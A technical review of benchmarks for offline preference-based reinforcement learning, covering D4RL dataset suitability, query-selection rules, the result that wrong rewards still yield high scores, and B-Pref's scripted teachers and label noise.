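| halfcheetah-medium-replay | 5% | 6% | 14% | 73% |

Only maze2d-umaze passes the 20% threshold with every algorithm. Halfcheetah-random is nearly useless for testing reward learning with BCQ and BEAR but excellent with CQL, which learned to run from the random recordings and scored 3,140.7, compared with 11.0 for AWR. Halfcheetah-medium-replay, which Shin and colleagues rejected based on AWR, would be a good test with CQL. A dataset's suitability depends on the algorithm as well as the recordings, so researchers who switch algorithms should check the threshold again.

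Results for other algorithms are similar. Behavioural cloning ignores rewards, so comparing it with an algorithm that uses them is a rough substitute for the test. In *CORL*, Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues (2022) ran both kinds of algorithm on D4RL, including robot-hand tasks that Shin and colleagues left out. On expert recordings of the hand opening a door, cloning had a normalised score of 105 and implicit Q-learning (IQL), which uses the task reward, scored 107. On the three mazes, cloning averaged 1 and IQL averaged 46. On hopper-medium-replay, cloning scored 30 and IQL scored 97, although the AWR test had measured 0% degradation there.

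Anyone repeating the test on current software would have to start almost from scratch. In *Minari*, Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026) call D4RL "still the default offline RL benchmark" but note that it depends on software nobody maintains. Their regenerated collection includes the kitchen and the mazes but not the traffic recordings or halfcheetah-random. The new mazes are also goal-conditioned, so the agent receives the goal as an input. A preference benchmark would have to hide that input, or the agent could learn the goal without any feedback. On these mazes, cloning, which ignores rewards, averaged 58.3 and IQL, which uses them, averaged 44.8, so the datasets that best tested reward learning may now be much less useful for it. However, three other reward-using algorithms beat cloning there, averaging 76.5 to 85.9.

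### Which pairs to ask about

With a fixed set of recordings, a program can search through many candidate pairs before it asks anything. Shin and colleagues compared random choice with two rules for finding informative pairs. The disagreement rule is the one Christiano and colleagues used, which favours pairs that split the reward models evenly. The other rule, expected information gain, also considers how confident each model is:

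$$\text{gain} = H(\text{average prediction}) - \text{average of } H(\text{each prediction})$$

Here $H$ is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for an even chance and 0 for a certainty. Suppose one model gives the first segment a 90% chance of winning and another gives it 10%. Their average is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while each model's own entropy is 0.47 bits, so the gain is 0.53 bits. If the models instead give 51% and 49%, the disagreement score is the same, but the gain is almost zero because each model's own entropy is also close to 1 bit.

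Both rules need several predictions for each pair. These came either from an ensemble of seven separately trained reward models or from a single model run 30 times with dropout, which switches off random parts of the model on each run.

The results below are scaled so that a random agent scores 0 and AWR trained on the task reward scores 100, whereas on D4RL's own scale 100 is an expert. The "constant reward" column shows the earlier test's results for the better of the two constant rewards, rescaled the same way.

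| Dataset | Constant reward | Random pairs | Ensemble, disagreement | Ensemble, information gain | Dropout, disagreement | Dropout, information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze2d-umaze | 13 | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 | 88.0 | 61.3 |
| maze2d-medium | -11 | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 | 52.6 | 44.4 |
| halfcheetah-random | 80 | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 | 84.4 | 91.7 |
| flow-merge-random | -73 | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 84.2 |
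| kitchen-complete | 75 | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 | 48.5 | 65.4 |

Shin and colleagues conclude that ensemble disagreement is the best rule because it came first on three of the five tasks and "outperforms the random baseline for all 5 tasks". The second claim is wrong, because ensemble disagreement beat the baseline on only four. On flow-merge-random, random pairs scored 110.1 and ensemble disagreement scored 89.0, and Shin and colleagues themselves say in discussing the traffic task that random queries did best. The 2021 version has the same mistake.

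The mazes give the most convincing evidence that the method works. Scores for maze2d-umaze and maze2d-medium are far above what a constant reward achieves after only 10 and 15 queries, about a minute's work at the speed of the 2017 contractors. The halfcheetah scores took 200 queries and are much weaker evidence, because the gap between 96.1 and 113.7 is about 52 points of raw return in a task where the expert collects 12,135. In the kitchen, a constant reward already scores 75, so random pairs added little, and both dropout methods did worse than the constant reward. The score of 158.8 reflects a small raw difference, about 0.5 instead of 0.3.

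The advantage of ensemble disagreement over random pairs also depends on how the scores are averaged. Shin and colleagues recalculated them with the interquartile mean. With three runs, this gives the middle one two-thirds of the weight, which reduces the effect of an unusual run. The lead fell from 14.8 points to 0.8 on maze2d-medium and from 17.6 to 2.3 on halfcheetah-random, but it grew in the kitchen environment. The recalculated table omits flow-merge-random, the only one of the five tasks where random pairs had scored higher.

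When CQL replaced AWR for the final training, choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement scored lower than choosing them at random on both mazes (54.8 versus 87.0, and 33.1 versus 41.1). Choosing them by ensemble information gain scored 100.4 and 115.4. The reward-learning procedure was the same, so the ranking of query rules seems to depend on which offline algorithm uses the learned reward. Shin and colleagues also suggest this and leave it for future work.

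A more direct check is how often the learned reward correctly ranks unseen pairs. After ten rounds on flow-merge-random, the reward trained on pairs chosen by ensemble disagreement was right 88.1% of the time, compared with 84.1% for random pairs, though the agent trained with random pairs collected more task reward. On maze2d-medium, ensemble information gain produced a more accurate reward than disagreement (82.4% against 78.3%) but a lower-scoring agent. After ten rounds, ensemble disagreement was more accurate than random pairs on all six tasks where the researchers measured this. Active selection therefore did help the reward models learn the teacher's preferences, but the evidence that it produces better agents is weaker.

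### Goals that no dataset was made for

Most D4RL tasks reward the agent for reaching a place or maintaining a speed. Shin and colleagues added tasks in which the teacher wants behavior the original designers hadn't planned. In one, the agent has to reach the goal in the medium maze without entering a region in the middle. After 25 queries chosen by ensemble disagreement, it learned to take a longer route around the region. In the open maze, different agents learned from the same recordings to circle counter-clockwise, circle clockwise, trace a "Z" or a digital "2", or stay near the top.

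One of the authors answered the queries for the counter-clockwise orbit. That is reasonable for a demonstration, but an author knows how the method works and which behaviour it should produce, so the result is weak evidence of how other people would fare. Shin and colleagues do not identify the teacher for the other shapes. They also judge the maze behaviours from drawings of the agent's path. Counting the runs that entered the forbidden region would have been easy and would have let researchers compare later methods on the task.

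The CartPole tasks do have numbers. The dataset holds 1,000 random runs, each exactly 200 steps long, so the agent gets no hint from early endings. From these recordings, agents learned either to balance the pole or to swing it round like a windmill in a chosen direction, while keeping the cart in view. The scores are the average number of steps, out of 200, that show the desired behaviour:

| Behaviour | In the recordings | Trained agent |
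|---|---|---|
| Balance | 23 | 111 |
| Windmill, clockwise | 71 | 128 |
| Windmill, counter-clockwise | 72 | 190 |

The design of these tasks helps rule out imitation as the explanation for a high score. An agent that only copied the recordings would score about the same as they do, so imitation alone can't explain 111 steps of balancing. One dataset is also used for three goals, two of which are opposites, and no single way of copying it could satisfy both.

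The windmill results also show how much luck or tuning may affect a score. The two directions are mirror images and were about equally common in the recordings, yet one agent managed 190 steps and the other 128. The difference must have come from the queries or the training, and testing only one direction would not have revealed it.

The new tasks have no upper reference. Nobody trained an agent on a hand-written windmill reward, so it's unclear whether 128 steps is a failure of the learned reward or close to the best that AWR can do with random recordings. The D4RL tasks have that reference, but an engineer could already program rewards for their goals.

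### The pilot with six people

The 2023 version adds a user study in which six participants each answered 100 queries to teach the agent a goal location in the medium maze. The ensemble took too long to retrain between questions, so the participants answered randomly chosen queries in advance, and each selection rule then picked 15 of the answered queries. The study therefore did not test active selection with a person waiting for the next question.

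With all 600 answers pooled, selection by ensemble disagreement scored 122.6, compared with 134.6 for the task reward. Shin and colleagues report that disagreement performed best, as in their simulations, but random selection scored 122.5. With each person's answers used separately, random selection did better for four of the six people and averaged 119.75. The reported average for disagreement is 117.25, though the individual scores average 117.75. The researchers think active selection needs a larger pool to choose from. That is plausible, but the pooled result barely supports it, since disagreement only tied with random selection even with six times as many answers.

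The pilot is more encouraging about the labels, because in this maze 15 answers from ordinary participants were about as useful as 15 perfect ones. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and an agent trained on the task reward scores 100, the pooled score of 122.6 becomes 87, compared with 86 for ensemble disagreement with the oracle teacher.

This was an easy case for people, though, because the participants had a definite place to aim for and could easily see which of two paths ended closer to it. All six also taught the agent to orbit the open maze, but the only evidence is again drawings. Yuan and colleagues later collected crowdsourced labels for D4RL datasets on a much larger scale, including for walking robots, where clips are harder to compare.

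## Why wrong rewards can still give good scores

Shin and colleagues suggested that an agent can do well without a useful reward by copying good recordings. That explains high scores on expert data, but not an agent that learns from mediocre recordings with a misleading reward and scores far higher than they do. Li, Misra and colleagues found many such agents in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They trained one on hopper-medium with every reward multiplied by -1, so the robot lost points for staying upright and moving forward. It still got a normalised score of 91.5. The recordings averaged 44.3, and an agent that cloned them scored 53.3.

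### Avoiding the unknown

An offline algorithm has to estimate the value of actions missing from its data. If it overestimates one, the agent will choose that action, and no new experience will correct the mistake. Modern offline algorithms are therefore pessimistic, which means they assume low value where there is little data. Some penalise departures from the recorded actions, and others lower the estimated value of anything rare in the data.

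A pessimistic agent tends to stay among recorded states and actions for as long as possible, which Li and colleagues call a survival instinct. Whether this also makes the agent do the task depends on the data. If good behaviour is the only way to stay among the recorded states, the agent will behave well whatever the reward.

An invented example shows why both conditions matter. A delivery cart drives for ten steps along a road with a ditch beside it. The task reward is 1 for each step on the road and 0 for each step in the ditch. Some of the recorded carts stay on the road for all ten steps, and others leave it after three. Negating the reward gives each step on the road a reward of -1 and leaves each step in the ditch at 0.

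| Data and algorithm | Value of staying on the road | Value of leaving after three steps | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings stop at the ditch; unrecorded steps count as 0 | -10 | -3 | Ditch |
| Recordings stop at the ditch; unrecorded steps count as -5 | -10 | -3 - 35 = -38 | Road |
| Recordings continue in the ditch | -10 | -3 | Ditch |

The algorithm in the first row isn't pessimistic, and in the third row the agent learns from the data that it can carry on in the ditch. Only the second row meets both conditions. There the agent would also stay on the road with a reward of zero (staying is worth 0 and leaving -35) or with the task reward (10 and -32). But the pessimism has to be strong enough. If unrecorded steps counted as -0.5, leaving would be worth -6.5 and the agent would drive into the ditch.

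A cart trained to copy these recordings would sometimes leave the road, because some recorded carts did. The pessimistic cart avoids this by looking ahead to where the recordings stop. Li and colleagues ran a similar test on a small grid, where the agent had to reach a key and avoid lava. In their data, runs that touched the lava ended early. The pessimistic agent reached the key with all three of their wrong rewards, while the cloning agent failed.

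They also prove a general version. Let $\tilde r$ be the wrong reward and $V_{\tilde r}(\pi)$ the return that a policy $\pi$ can expect under it. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm then approximately solves

$$\max_\pi V_{\tilde r}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to } \pi \text{ staying within the data}$$

The data have a positive bias if, for every wrong reward under consideration, every solution to this problem earns nearly as much task reward as the best policy. The proof assumes that the data cover everything the best policy would do. It applies to several algorithms, including ATAC and PSPI, which are pessimistic by design. The paper doesn't prove the result for IQL or CQL, which are more widely used.

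### Zero, random and negated rewards on D4RL

Li and colleagues tested five algorithms on 15 D4RL datasets for hopper, halfcheetah and walker2d, a two-legged robot that can fall over. They replaced the rewards with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the negated task reward. The table shows some of the scores, each averaged over ten seeds.

| Dataset | Algorithm | Task reward | Zero | Random | Negated | Task reward, falls removed |
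|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | ATAC | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 | 88.1 |
| hopper-medium | IQL | 57.4 | 53.1 | 59.0 | 63.0 | 43.0 |
| hopper-medium-replay | ATAC | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 | 99.4 |
| hopper-medium-replay | IQL | 61.0 | 16.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 6.1 |
| walker2d-medium | CQL | 81.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 14.5 | 2.1 |
| halfcheetah-random | CQL | 30.7 | 1.0 | -1.4 | -5.4 | n/a |
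| halfcheetah-medium | CQL | 57.2 | 43.2 | 43.5 | 42.7 | n/a |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | CQL | 75.2 | 81.2 | 69.6 | 42.4 | n/a |

Hopper-medium has the same kind of bias as the cart data. A run ends when the robot falls, so a recording's score is almost proportional to its length. ATAC trained with the negated reward kept the robot up for 998 of 1,000 steps on average, compared with 457 in the recordings.

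The effect is weaker on hopper-medium-replay because its recordings include many ways to stay up, some much better than others, and the agent needs a reward to choose between them. Halfcheetah runs don't end when the agent falls, so all the recordings last 1,000 steps and their length doesn't indicate quality. On halfcheetah-random, CQL needed the task reward, as it had in Shin and colleagues' test. But on halfcheetah-medium, CQL still got about three-quarters of the full score with wrong rewards by imitating the recordings.

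The failures of IQL and CQL on hopper and walker2d are harder to interpret. For the wrong-reward runs on these two robots, Li and colleagues removed the steps in which the robot falls, since otherwise an agent could stay within the data by falling. With the task reward and the same steps removed (the last column of the table), CQL scored 2.1 on walker2d-medium, about as low as with zero rewards, and IQL scored 6.1 on hopper-medium-replay. Removing the steps is enough to make these agents fail, so their low scores with wrong rewards don't show that they needed a better reward. ATAC scored about the same with and without the falls, so its results are much better evidence.

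Even ATAC's wrong-reward runs used some information about the task. Deleting the falls requires knowing that falling is bad. The researchers also used the normalised score in trial runs to choose settings for each dataset and each wrong reward from up to four candidates. This score comes from the task reward, so the results probably overstate how well someone would do without access to it.

### The same test on a robot arm

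Li and colleagues also ran the test on 15 tasks from Meta-World, a collection of simulated jobs for a robot arm, such as pressing a button or opening a drawer. Each dataset had 10 runs by a scripted expert and 100 runs by the same expert with random noise added to its actions. They measured how often the trained agent succeeded with goals that weren't in the data.

Across the 15 tasks, CQL succeeded on average 48% of the time with the task reward, 43% with zero rewards, 42% with random rewards and 42% with negated ones. Most of the difference comes from one task, opening a door, where the success rate fell from 82% with the task reward to between 0% and 12% with the others. Without that task, the four averages are 46%, 45%, 44% and 45%. On five of the tasks, CQL succeeded less than 10% of the time with every reward, so those results show only that it couldn't do them.

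The researchers partly introduced this bias themselves. In the original Meta-World, every run lasts 500 steps, whether or not the agent succeeds. They changed it so that success ends the run, and the algorithms treat a finished task as a state in which the agent can stay forever. Failed runs still stop after 500 steps. The researchers say that data from the unmodified environment would generally not have this bias.

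### What this means for a benchmark

Li and colleagues see practical advantages in this. An offline agent can tolerate a badly designed reward, and if the data contain only safe states, it will tend to stay safe. But this tolerance is a defect in a benchmark of reward learning. If a preference method scores 90 on hopper-medium with ATAC, we can't tell from that score whether its learned reward is any good, because ATAC scores 94 with a reward of zero.

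They recommend training on wrong rewards as well as the true one, and estimate a dataset's bias as

$$\text{bias} = \frac{J^*}{\max\left(J^* - \min(J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{random}}, J_{\text{negated}}),\ 0\right)}$$

where each $J$ is the agent's task return after training on that reward, and $J^*$ is an estimate of the best possible return. If the best score is taken to be 100, ATAC's results give 100/8.5, or about 12, for hopper-medium and about 1.9 for hopper-medium-replay.

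The estimated bias is the wrong number for choosing preference datasets, because it uses the worst of the three results. On halfcheetah-medium-expert, it is low, at about 1.7, because CQL did badly with the negated reward. But a negated reward is misleading, and a reward model that has learned nothing is more likely to resemble zeros or noise. CQL scored higher with zeros than with the task reward, so a good score on this dataset is no evidence that a reward model learned anything. Shin and colleagues' degradation percentage, which uses the best alternative instead of the worst, would be 0% here.

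Some preference methods add pessimism of their own. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Kang and Oh, 2025) trains a policy against an opponent that adjusts the learned reward. The policy is trained to outscore the recorded behaviour by as much as possible, while the opponent is trained to reduce that margin, with a penalty for moving away from the reward fitted to the labels. This protects the policy from errors in the fitted reward. But a policy that behaves exactly like the recordings has a margin of zero under any reward, so it is always a safe choice. If the labels contained no information, an agent trained this way would probably fall back on the recorded behaviour, and it would still score well if that behaviour was good.

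### Datasets on which wrong rewards fail

Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) made new datasets for this reason in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. They note that most offline preference papers had used D4RL, and they considered the existing alternatives, including the one by Shin and colleagues, to have been tried with too few labels. They put the number at 100 or fewer, although the halfcheetah runs used 200.

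Their main datasets come from Meta-World. They trained an online agent on the task reward, using three seeds, and saved its replay buffer, the store of past experience it learns from. They stopped training when the agent's success rate was near 50%. Because they checked only every 50,000 steps, the final rate ranged from 32% for sweep to 78% for lever-pull. The datasets therefore include everything from aimless movement to fairly competent behavior, the kind of variety that weakened the survival instinct on hopper-medium-replay.

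To check the datasets, Choi and colleagues trained IQL on each with the task reward and with the same three wrong rewards. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over six seeds. The last column shows results for an ordinary reward model fitted to 500 preference labels.

| Task | Task reward | Zero | Random | Negated | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| button-press-topdown | 88.3 | 12.1 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 9.6 |
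| box-close | 93.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10.3 |
| dial-turn | 75.4 | 16.1 | 13.9 | 2.4 | 50.2 |
| sweep | 98.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 79.8 |
| button-press-topdown-wall | 56.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| sweep-into | 78.8 | 24.7 | 23.4 | 0.1 | 24.8 |
| drawer-open | 100.0 | 25.7 | 22.3 | 0.0 | 98.1 |
| lever-pull | 98.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 50.5 |

On average the agent succeeded 86% of the time with the task reward and 10% with zeros. Li and colleagues also used drawer-open, where CQL succeeded 78% of the time with the task reward and 84% with the negated one. On the new dataset, IQL's success rates were 100% and 0%. The two experiments also differ in algorithm and in how runs end, so the change of dataset may not explain the whole reversal, but the task itself clearly doesn't determine whether the reward matters.

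The learned reward averaged 40%, well above a reward of zero and well below the task reward, which leaves room to measure a better method's improvement. On button-press-topdown and sweep-into, a reward learned from 500 labels did no better than a reward of zero, a failure that a biased dataset would hide.

Choi and colleagues made two other sets. Three walking and hopping tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, another collection of simulated robots, passed the same check less decisively. On walker-walk, training with zero rewards gave a return of 190 and random rewards gave 234, compared with 840 for the task reward. The "medium-expert" sets for Meta-World mix 50 expert runs of the task with 50 expert runs for other object positions, 100 expert runs of a different task and 400 random or half-random runs. An agent that stays near these data is unlikely to do the right task by accident, and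 training with zero rewards gave success rates of 5% or less.

### What the new datasets can measure

The labels come from a scripted teacher that compares 25-step segments. Each step is worth up to 10 points, and the teacher labels the pair a tie when the segments' totals differ by less than 12.5 points.

Choi and colleagues built the datasets to test their own method, LiRE, which arranges segments in a ranked list. To place a new segment, LiRE compares it with the one in the middle of the list, then with the one in the middle of the upper or lower half, and so on. The list implies an order for every pair, including pairs that the teacher never compared. With 500 queries, LiRE averaged 75%, compared with 40% for the ordinary reward model.

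Part of that lead comes from how the researchers fitted the rewards. LiRE also replaces the exponentials in the Bradley-Terry formula with the reward totals, which increases the differences between good segments. With the usual formula, LiRE averaged only 46%. But when the researchers fitted the reward models for 5,000 passes through the labels instead of 300, LiRE with the usual formula rose to 75% and the ordinary model to 57%. Longer training alone would therefore have improved the ordinary model by 16 points, which matters to anyone who reuses the published baselines.

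Choosing queries by disagreement, for which the D4RL evidence was weak, shows almost no benefit on these datasets either, even though they are sensitive to the reward. The method of Shin and colleagues averaged 43% with either 500 or 1,000 queries, while the ordinary model with random pairs reached 40% with 500 and 44% with 1,000.

A dataset can pass the wrong-reward check and still be a poor test for other reasons. Drawer-open is too easy, since the ordinary model already scores 98%. On button-press-topdown-wall, LiRE reached 79% while the agent trained on the task reward reached 56%, so the task reward isn't an upper limit there. Choi and colleagues suggest that rewards learned from preferences can be easier to learn from, which is plausible, but it means a higher score doesn't require a learned reward that is closer to the task reward. They also ran the check only with IQL. ATAC and PSPI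 did best with wrong rewards in the earlier experiments, so anyone who wants to use them on these datasets should repeat the check.

### Which datasets people use now

*Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) adopted the Meta-World replay datasets for the same reason, that high returns on D4RL are possible with incorrect rewards. Its method uses one expert demonstration to decide which steps in a segment deserve most of the credit for a preference. The paper found that an ordinary reward model gives nearly the same reward to every step of a segment in box-close, because a comparison between two segments constrains only their total rewards. A nearly flat reward would have done little harm on hopper-medium, so a researcher using only that dataset might never have noticed the problem.

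Sharing datasets hasn't made the results comparable. On lever-pull, Gao and colleagues report 98% for the ordinary reward model with 100 labels, while Choi and colleagues report 51% with 500. On sweep, Gao and colleagues report 28% for LiRE with 200 labels, while Choi and colleagues, who introduced the method, report 77%. Both papers use IQL for the final training, so the difference must come from something else, such as the settings or the choice of segments. It is larger than most of the gaps between methods in either paper. For now, comparing methods within one paper is safer than comparing them across the two.

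Younis and colleagues noted that D4RL is still the default benchmark, but they were writing about offline learning in general, where the data includes the task reward and no reward model needs to be evaluated. Preference researchers who want to compare their work with older D4RL results can still do so if they add a run with all rewards set to zero. This run needs no labels, and it took Li and colleagues about five and a half hours on a rented machine.

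## Scripted teachers and simulated human error

Choi and colleagues built datasets on which the reward matters, but a scripted teacher still answers the queries, and its answers are always right except that it calls close pairs ties. People misread clips, lose concentration and press the wrong key. B-Pref adds errors to a scripted teacher so that researchers can measure how much error a method tolerates before they hire labellers.

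### Why programs answer the queries

Benchmarks use scripted teachers mainly because human labels are expensive. B-Pref allows up to 20,000 queries for a single training run, and a program answers each one instantly.

In online learning, researchers can't avoid this cost by collecting human answers once and sharing them, because each agent produces its own behaviour and therefore its own queries. A script can answer any query, and another laboratory that runs the same code gets the same teacher. Researchers also know the right answer to each query and can identify a scripted teacher's errors, because they put them there. A person who prefers the segment with less task reward, by contrast, may have made a mistake or may want something else.

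### The teacher's four steps

Lee and colleagues wrote one program for all their teachers and gave it five settings. Two are thresholds, $\delta_{\text{skip}}$ and $\delta_{\text{equal}}$. The other three are $\beta$, which controls how reliably the teacher picks the better segment, $\gamma$, which controls how much the start of a clip counts, and $\epsilon$, the chance of an accidental wrong answer. Given two segments of $H$ steps, the program works as follows:

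1. It adds up the task reward of each segment. If both totals are below $\delta_{\text{skip}}$, it declines to answer, like a person who sees nothing worth choosing in either clip.
2. If the totals differ by less than $\delta_{\text{equal}}$, it calls the segments equally good.
3. Otherwise it draws a winner at random, using the probability below.
4. With probability $\epsilon$ it then names the loser instead, like a person who presses the wrong key.

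The probability in the third step is

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r^1_t\right)}{\exp\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r^1_t\right) + \exp\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r^2_t\right)}$$

where $r^1_t$ and $r^2_t$ are the task rewards of the two segments at step $t$. This is the Bradley-Terry model with two additions. At $\beta = 0$ every answer is a coin toss, and as $\beta$ grows the better segment wins more and more reliably. The discount $\gamma$ works backwards from the one in an agent's return. It gives full weight to the last step and less to earlier ones, because the teacher has just watched the end of the clip.

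### Six teachers answer one query

The oracle teacher has an infinite $\beta$, no discount, no accidents and both thresholds at zero. Each of the other five teachers changes one of these settings, so a researcher can see the effect of each kind of imperfection separately.

Task rewards differ in scale, so Lee and colleagues let the two thresholds follow the agent's progress:

$$\delta = 0.1 \times \frac{H}{T} \times R_{\text{avg}}$$

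Here $T$ is the length of an episode and $R_{\text{avg}}$ is the agent's current average return, so the threshold is a tenth of the reward the agent now collects, on average, over the length of a segment.

Suppose the first of two three-step segments has rewards of (1, 0, 0), the second has (0, 0, 0.9), and the agent currently averages 0.5 points per step. The threshold is then 0.15.

| Teacher | Changed setting | Answer |
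|---|---|---|
| Oracle | None | First |
| Stoc | $\beta = 1$ | First, 52.5% of the time |
| Mistake | $\epsilon = 0.1$ | First, 90% of the time |
| Skip | $\delta_{\text{skip}}$ above zero | First |
| Equal | $\delta_{\text{equal}}$ above zero | Tie |
| Myopic | $\gamma = 0.9$ | Second |

The totals are 1 and 0.9, so Oracle picks the first segment. Stoc, short for stochastic, does so with probability $1/(1+e^{-0.1})$, or 52.5%. Skip answers because at least one total is above 0.15, and Equal calls a tie because the totals are only 0.1 apart. For Myopic, the first segment's point is two steps old and counts for $0.9^2 = 0.81$, while the second segment's 0.9 keeps its full value. (The supplement gives Mistake an error rate of 0, which would make it another Oracle. The main text's 0.1 must be the intended value.)

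Myopic's error is systematic, unlike those of Stoc and Mistake. If someone put this query to Stoc or Mistake a thousand times, most of the answers would very probably be right, but Myopic would give the same wrong answer every time. More labels therefore reduce the damage from random errors but not from Myopic's short memory, which leads the agent to learn a slightly different goal. In a 50-step segment, the last ten steps carry about 65% of Myopic's weight. This may matter little for steady walking, where the end of a clip looks much like the rest. It would matter more in a task where the agent does something bad early and then recovers.

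Skip and Equal make no errors. They have more answers to choose from than Oracle, which must pick a winner however small the difference.

### One beta, many error rates

Setting $\beta$ to 1 doesn't determine how often Stoc is wrong, because the formula depends on the difference in reward, and the scale of the rewards is arbitrary. Multiplying every reward in the example by 10 would leave the task unchanged, but Stoc would pick the first segment 73% of the time. With a factor of 100, it would be wrong about once in 22,000 queries.

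B-Pref's own tasks have different reward scales. A step is worth up to 1 point in its walking tasks, which use 50-step segments, and up to 10 points in its robot-arm tasks, which use 25-step segments. The maximum segment score is therefore 50 for walking and 250 for the robot arm. When two segments' scores differ by 2% of the maximum, Stoc mislabels the pair 27% of the time on the walking tasks and 0.7% of the time on the robot arm. A method that performs well with Stoc on the robot arm may therefore do so because its labels were more accurate.

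Stoc's error rate also changes during training. Early on, a walking robot might produce segments worth 1 and 2 points, and Stoc would rank them correctly 73% of the time. Later it might produce segments worth 20 and 40, and Stoc would almost never be wrong, although the second segment is worth twice as much as the first in both pairs. Mistake avoids this problem because its error rate is always 10%, but a person would probably make fewer errors on obvious pairs than on close ones. A researcher who wants comparable teachers could choose $\beta$ separately for each task, so that the teacher's error rate on a fixed sample of pairs is the same in every task.

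### The agents and their tasks

B-Pref has four tasks. In Walker-walk and Quadruped-walk, from the DeepMind Control Suite, the agent has to make a two-legged and a four-legged robot walk. In Button Press and Sweep Into, from Meta-World, it controls a robot arm.

Lee and colleagues tested two methods, PrefPPO and PEBBLE. PrefPPO is their version of the 2017 method by Christiano and colleagues, using a newer learning algorithm called PPO. PPO trains only on fresh experience and then discards it, so it never uses rewards assigned by an older reward model. PEBBLE uses an algorithm called SAC, which learns from all the experience so far. PEBBLE therefore needs far fewer steps in the environment, but it has to update its stored rewards when the reward model changes.

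Before the first query, a PEBBLE agent explores with the reward $\log \lVert s - s^k \rVert$, the logarithm of the distance from the current state to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the states visited so far. It therefore earns more for going where it has visited few nearby states. The researchers gave PrefPPO the same exploration phase and the same rule for choosing queries, so the main difference between the two methods is whether the agent reuses old experience.

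The walking tasks allow 500, 1,000 or 2,000 queries for PEBBLE, in batches of 50 to 200. The robot-arm tasks allow 10,000 or 20,000. Even 10,000 is about 14 times the number of human answers per task in the 2017 robotics experiments. Scripted labels cost little, so it is easy to test methods with numbers of queries that few projects could afford to put to real people.

Lee and colleagues ran each method ten times with each teacher. For the robot arm, they scored each run by its success rate. For the other tasks, they divided the agent's return by the return of an agent trained on the task reward. They then averaged the middle half of the runs.

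### Wrong answers hurt most

PEBBLE beat PrefPPO on most tasks, and its lead was large on the robot arm tasks. Both methods did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers, but often did badly with the Mistake and Stoc teachers.

The result for Stoc is striking because Stoc answers exactly as the reward model assumes, using the Bradley-Terry formula with $\beta = 1$. With unlimited answers, Stoc would even be more informative than Oracle, since the share of answers a segment wins shows how much better it is, while Oracle shows only which segment is better. At B-Pref's budgets, the harm from wrong answers evidently outweighed the benefit of this extra information.

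On Quadruped, agents learned more from Equal and Skip than from Oracle. Equal's advantage probably comes from close pairs, which it labels as ties. Oracle labels a lead of 0.01 points the same way as a lead of 30, which trains the reward model to push the two totals apart, whereas a tie trains it to keep them close. Lee and colleagues' code for Skip leaves out pairs in which both segments are poor, although they describe it as leaving out pairs with similar behaviour. The threshold for a poor segment rises as the agent improves, so Skip may help by dropping comparisons between two clumsy attempts from early in training.

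An error rate of 10% removes nearly half the information in a label. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, an error-free answer conveys 1 bit, and an answer that is wrong with probability $\epsilon$ conveys $1 - H(\epsilon)$ bits, where $H$ is the binary entropy. That is 0.53 bits at 10%, 0.28 at 20%, 0.12 at 30% and 0.03 at 40%. Even an ideal learner would need about twice as many answers at 10% as with no errors, and about 34 times as many at 40%.

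*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) measured how PEBBLE's performance declines as the share of randomly flipped labels grows. The table shows average returns over five runs. Return scales differ between tasks, so only numbers within a row are comparable.

| Task | 10% flipped | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 864 | 563 | 535 | 127 |
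| HalfCheetah-run | 635 | 584 | 466 | 234 |
| Quadruped-walk | 268 | 175 | 130 | 98 |
| Button Press | 2,216 | 1,103 | 259 | 237 |
| Sweep Into | 850 | 217 | 115 | 37 |

The robot-arm scores fall by half or more when the share of flipped labels rises from 10% to 20%, even though those tasks had 20,000 queries and the first two tasks had 1,000. Scores also vary widely between runs. On Sweep Into with 10% of labels flipped, the standard deviation is 934, which is larger than the average.

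Label smoothing, which trains the reward model on the assumption that some labels are wrong, hardly helped when Lee and colleagues tried it on Walker with the Mistake teacher and 500 queries. They replaced each label of 1 with 0.95 and each 0 with 0.05. This corresponds to an error rate of 5%, which was too low for the Mistake teacher, because it gets 10% of answers wrong.

### Which queries to ask, and when

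Lee and colleagues compared six ways of choosing queries on Quadruped with PEBBLE. Two rules pick the pairs the reward model is least sure about. One is the disagreement rule, and the other picks pairs where a single network's prediction is close to even. A third, coverage, picks pairs that are as different as possible from one another. Two more combine coverage with uncertainty, and the last picks at random. The uncertainty rules did best. Coverage was no better than random and took longer to compute.

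With the Equal teacher, the uncertainty rules received more ties than the other rules and still produced better agents. This is good evidence that ties are useful answers. It also suggests a danger with teachers like Stoc. These teachers are wrong most often on close pairs, so a rule that selects close pairs will receive a larger share of wrong labels.

Disagreement looks better here than it did in the offline experiments, where it often produced agents no better than those trained on random pairs. An online agent changes its behaviour after each batch of answers, so good queries may have more chance to help. But B-Pref tested the rules on only one task, which is not enough to be sure.

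The researchers compared equal batches of queries with batches that shrink during training, starting at twice the size, and batches that grow, starting at half the size. Neither alternative brought a large gain on most tasks, though this test used only Oracle. The timing of queries could matter more with Stoc, because its error rate is highest early in training, when the agent gets little reward.

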